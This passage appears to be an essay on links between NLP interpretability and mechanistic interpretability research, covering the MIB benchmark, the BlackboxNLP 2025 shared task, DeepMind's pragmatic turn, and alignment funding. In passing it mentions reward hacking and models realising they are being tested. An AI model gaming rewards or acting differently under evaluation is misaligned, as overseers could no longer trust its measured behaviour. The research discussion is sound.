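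The second part tests whether a method has found a concept in a network's activations. For example, a network might complete "Paris is on the continent of" with "Europe". Researchers take the features they think store the continent and replace their values with those from a sentence about an Asian city. If they are right, the network should then answer "Asia". Geiger and colleagues had used this technique, called an interchange intervention, in 2020. The test works for any method that can translate activations into features and back, whether the features are single neurons, principal components, directions learned from labelled examples or the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

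On this test, a supervised method from Geiger's group called distributed alignment search did best, while SAE features did no better than plain neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it learns from examples of the swaps that the benchmark uses for scoring. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark reflects a judgement about what matters to a field. MIB rewards methods that locate a mechanism and confirm it by intervention, so a probe useful only for warning of a problem would get little credit.

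The benchmark results also show how much combining the two traditions can help. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, uses gradients to estimate the results of many patches at once. Other researchers combined it with integrated gradients, a 2017 method for explaining which inputs influenced a network's output. On the task with Mary and John, the combination cut the average distance from 1 for Qwen-2.5 from 0.15 to 0.02, compared with 0.72 for a random ranking. It made no difference for GPT-2, and it slightly worsened a Llama model's result on the harder set of science questions.

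### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP then made MIB the basis of a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten methods from four teams, all scored on test data hidden from the teams. In the circuit track, averaging the rankings of several methods scored best on finding helpful parts of the network, while discarding connections whose effects changed sign between samples scored especially well on matching the whole network's behavior.

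The competition reached fewer people than the number of teams suggests. Eight of the nine people who wrote one entry also worked on another, and two of the organisers, Dana Arad and Belinkov, co-wrote a third. Teams submitted circuits for only some of the models and tasks, perhaps because they lacked computing power, so many results are missing. The entries did draw on both literatures. For example, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), by Mondorf and colleagues, cites both the 2020 study of gender bias that introduced patching to NLP and recent MI work on circuits.

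Arad and colleagues also applied a lesson from probing to a newer method. One entry used a nonlinear network to map activations to features, and raised the score for swapping continents in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 83%. They warned that such a flexible mapping might find features that the model itself does not contain, just as a probe can memorise its training words. A simpler mapping scored 84%, so the extra flexibility brought no clear benefit. They called for more controls but did not run one like Hewitt and Liang's random labels.

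For 2026, BlackboxNLP added a special track on the reproducibility and reliability of interpretability research. The track gives researchers a reason to repeat earlier work deliberately and say so.

### The pragmatic turn at Google DeepMind

A research group can also end up using older methods without setting out to read older papers. After its disappointing work on SAEs, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind stopped asking whether it was on track to explain a whole network and started asking what each technique could do. In a talk, Nanda says the team starts from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from realising they are in a test, and chooses a task it can measure today as a stand-in. Researchers may explore freely at first, but after about two weeks they look for a task that can test whether they have found anything true and useful.

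This makes a method's origin less important. If a linear probe detects harmful requests better than an SAE does, the team should use the probe, whichever community developed it. Nanda also considers careful study of a model's behaviour suitable work for interpretability researchers, even when it doesn't examine the model's internals, which removes another boundary between them and NLP researchers.

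The approach has limits as a way to reconnect the communities. A team can include a linear probe among its baselines without knowing why NLP researchers came to distrust high probe scores. The stand-in task can also be too easy, as the word-counting baseline on AxBench suggested. A team that knows the older literature is more likely to notice this.

The organisers of the 2026 ICML workshop built its programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches to mechanistic interpretability. Researchers' main public disagreement is now about what the field should try to achieve, and some people from NLP are on the pragmatic side without having changed their methods.

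### Beyond interpretability

Other parts of alignment research have had fewer joint projects of this kind, and there is less evidence about them. AAAI, a large general AI conference, added a special track on AI alignment for its 2025 meeting. Such a track gives alignment papers academic reviewers, but it could separate them from papers on robustness or reinforcement learning that address the same problems under other names.

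Some funders have tried to recruit academics directly. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million that invited proposals from fields including economics and complexity theory. Economists would be useful because alignment researchers took a long time to connect reward hacking with the theory of incentive pay. But the grants pay for new research, and recipients may not compare their results with what the other community has already published.

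Reinforcement learning researchers and alignment researchers have long shared the large conferences. The workshops ICML (2026) announced for that year included one on reinforcement learning from "world feedback", which is close to the subject of Byrnes's dispute with Silver and Sutton, and another on the safety and security of AI agents. The titles don't show whether the speakers came from both communities or whether anyone answered the older objections. The Alignment Journal has made a more direct link by appointing the reinforcement learning researcher Benjamin Van Roy as a senior editor, but the appointment is too recent to have had a visible effect.

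Another ICML workshop that year aimed to connect AI safety researchers with people who work on policy and on AI's benefits to society. That divide is closer to the one Roytburg and Miller measured between AI safety and AI ethics than to the one between alignment research and academic machine learning.

### Sharing a label and sharing a literature

Researchers can call their work mechanistic or publish at ICML without reading the other community's work, whether in forum posts or the ACL proceedings. Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 that adopting the term "mechanistic" had not fully unified the NLP and mechanistic interpretability (MI) communities. NLP researchers still made more use of linguistics and automata theory (the mathematics of simple abstract machines), while MI researchers were especially interested in how networks change during training. NLP researchers had also studied training,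 and had worked on sparse representations since at least 2018, so MI researchers could still miss relevant earlier work.

Citations for activation patching are better evidence that reading habits changed. Nanda helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop, whose website, unlike Nanda's 2022 guide, cited the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues among the sources of such techniques. In 2025, MIB cited both alongside Redwood Research's causal scrubbing, and explained that "resampling ablations" and "interchange interventions" refer to the same kind of experiment.

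However, Geiger helped organise the 2024 workshop and led the work on MIB with Mueller, so these documents may show only that researchers get credit when they are involved. A few people account for much of the contact between the communities. Geiger and Bau both took part in the ICML 2024 workshop, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* and MIB, while Belinkov took part in BlackboxNLP, NEMI, MIB and the shared task. Much of this contact could end if they moved on to other subjects.

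A fairer test would cover researchers who had no part in these projects. The ICML workshop accepted 93 papers in 2024 and many more in 2026. Somebody could take a random sample from each year, exclude papers by the organisers and their co-authors, and count how many discuss NLP interpretability work from before 2021 and how many compare a new method with a linear probe. A paper should count only if it uses the earlier work in its argument or experiments, since an entry in the reference list may have come from an AI tool.
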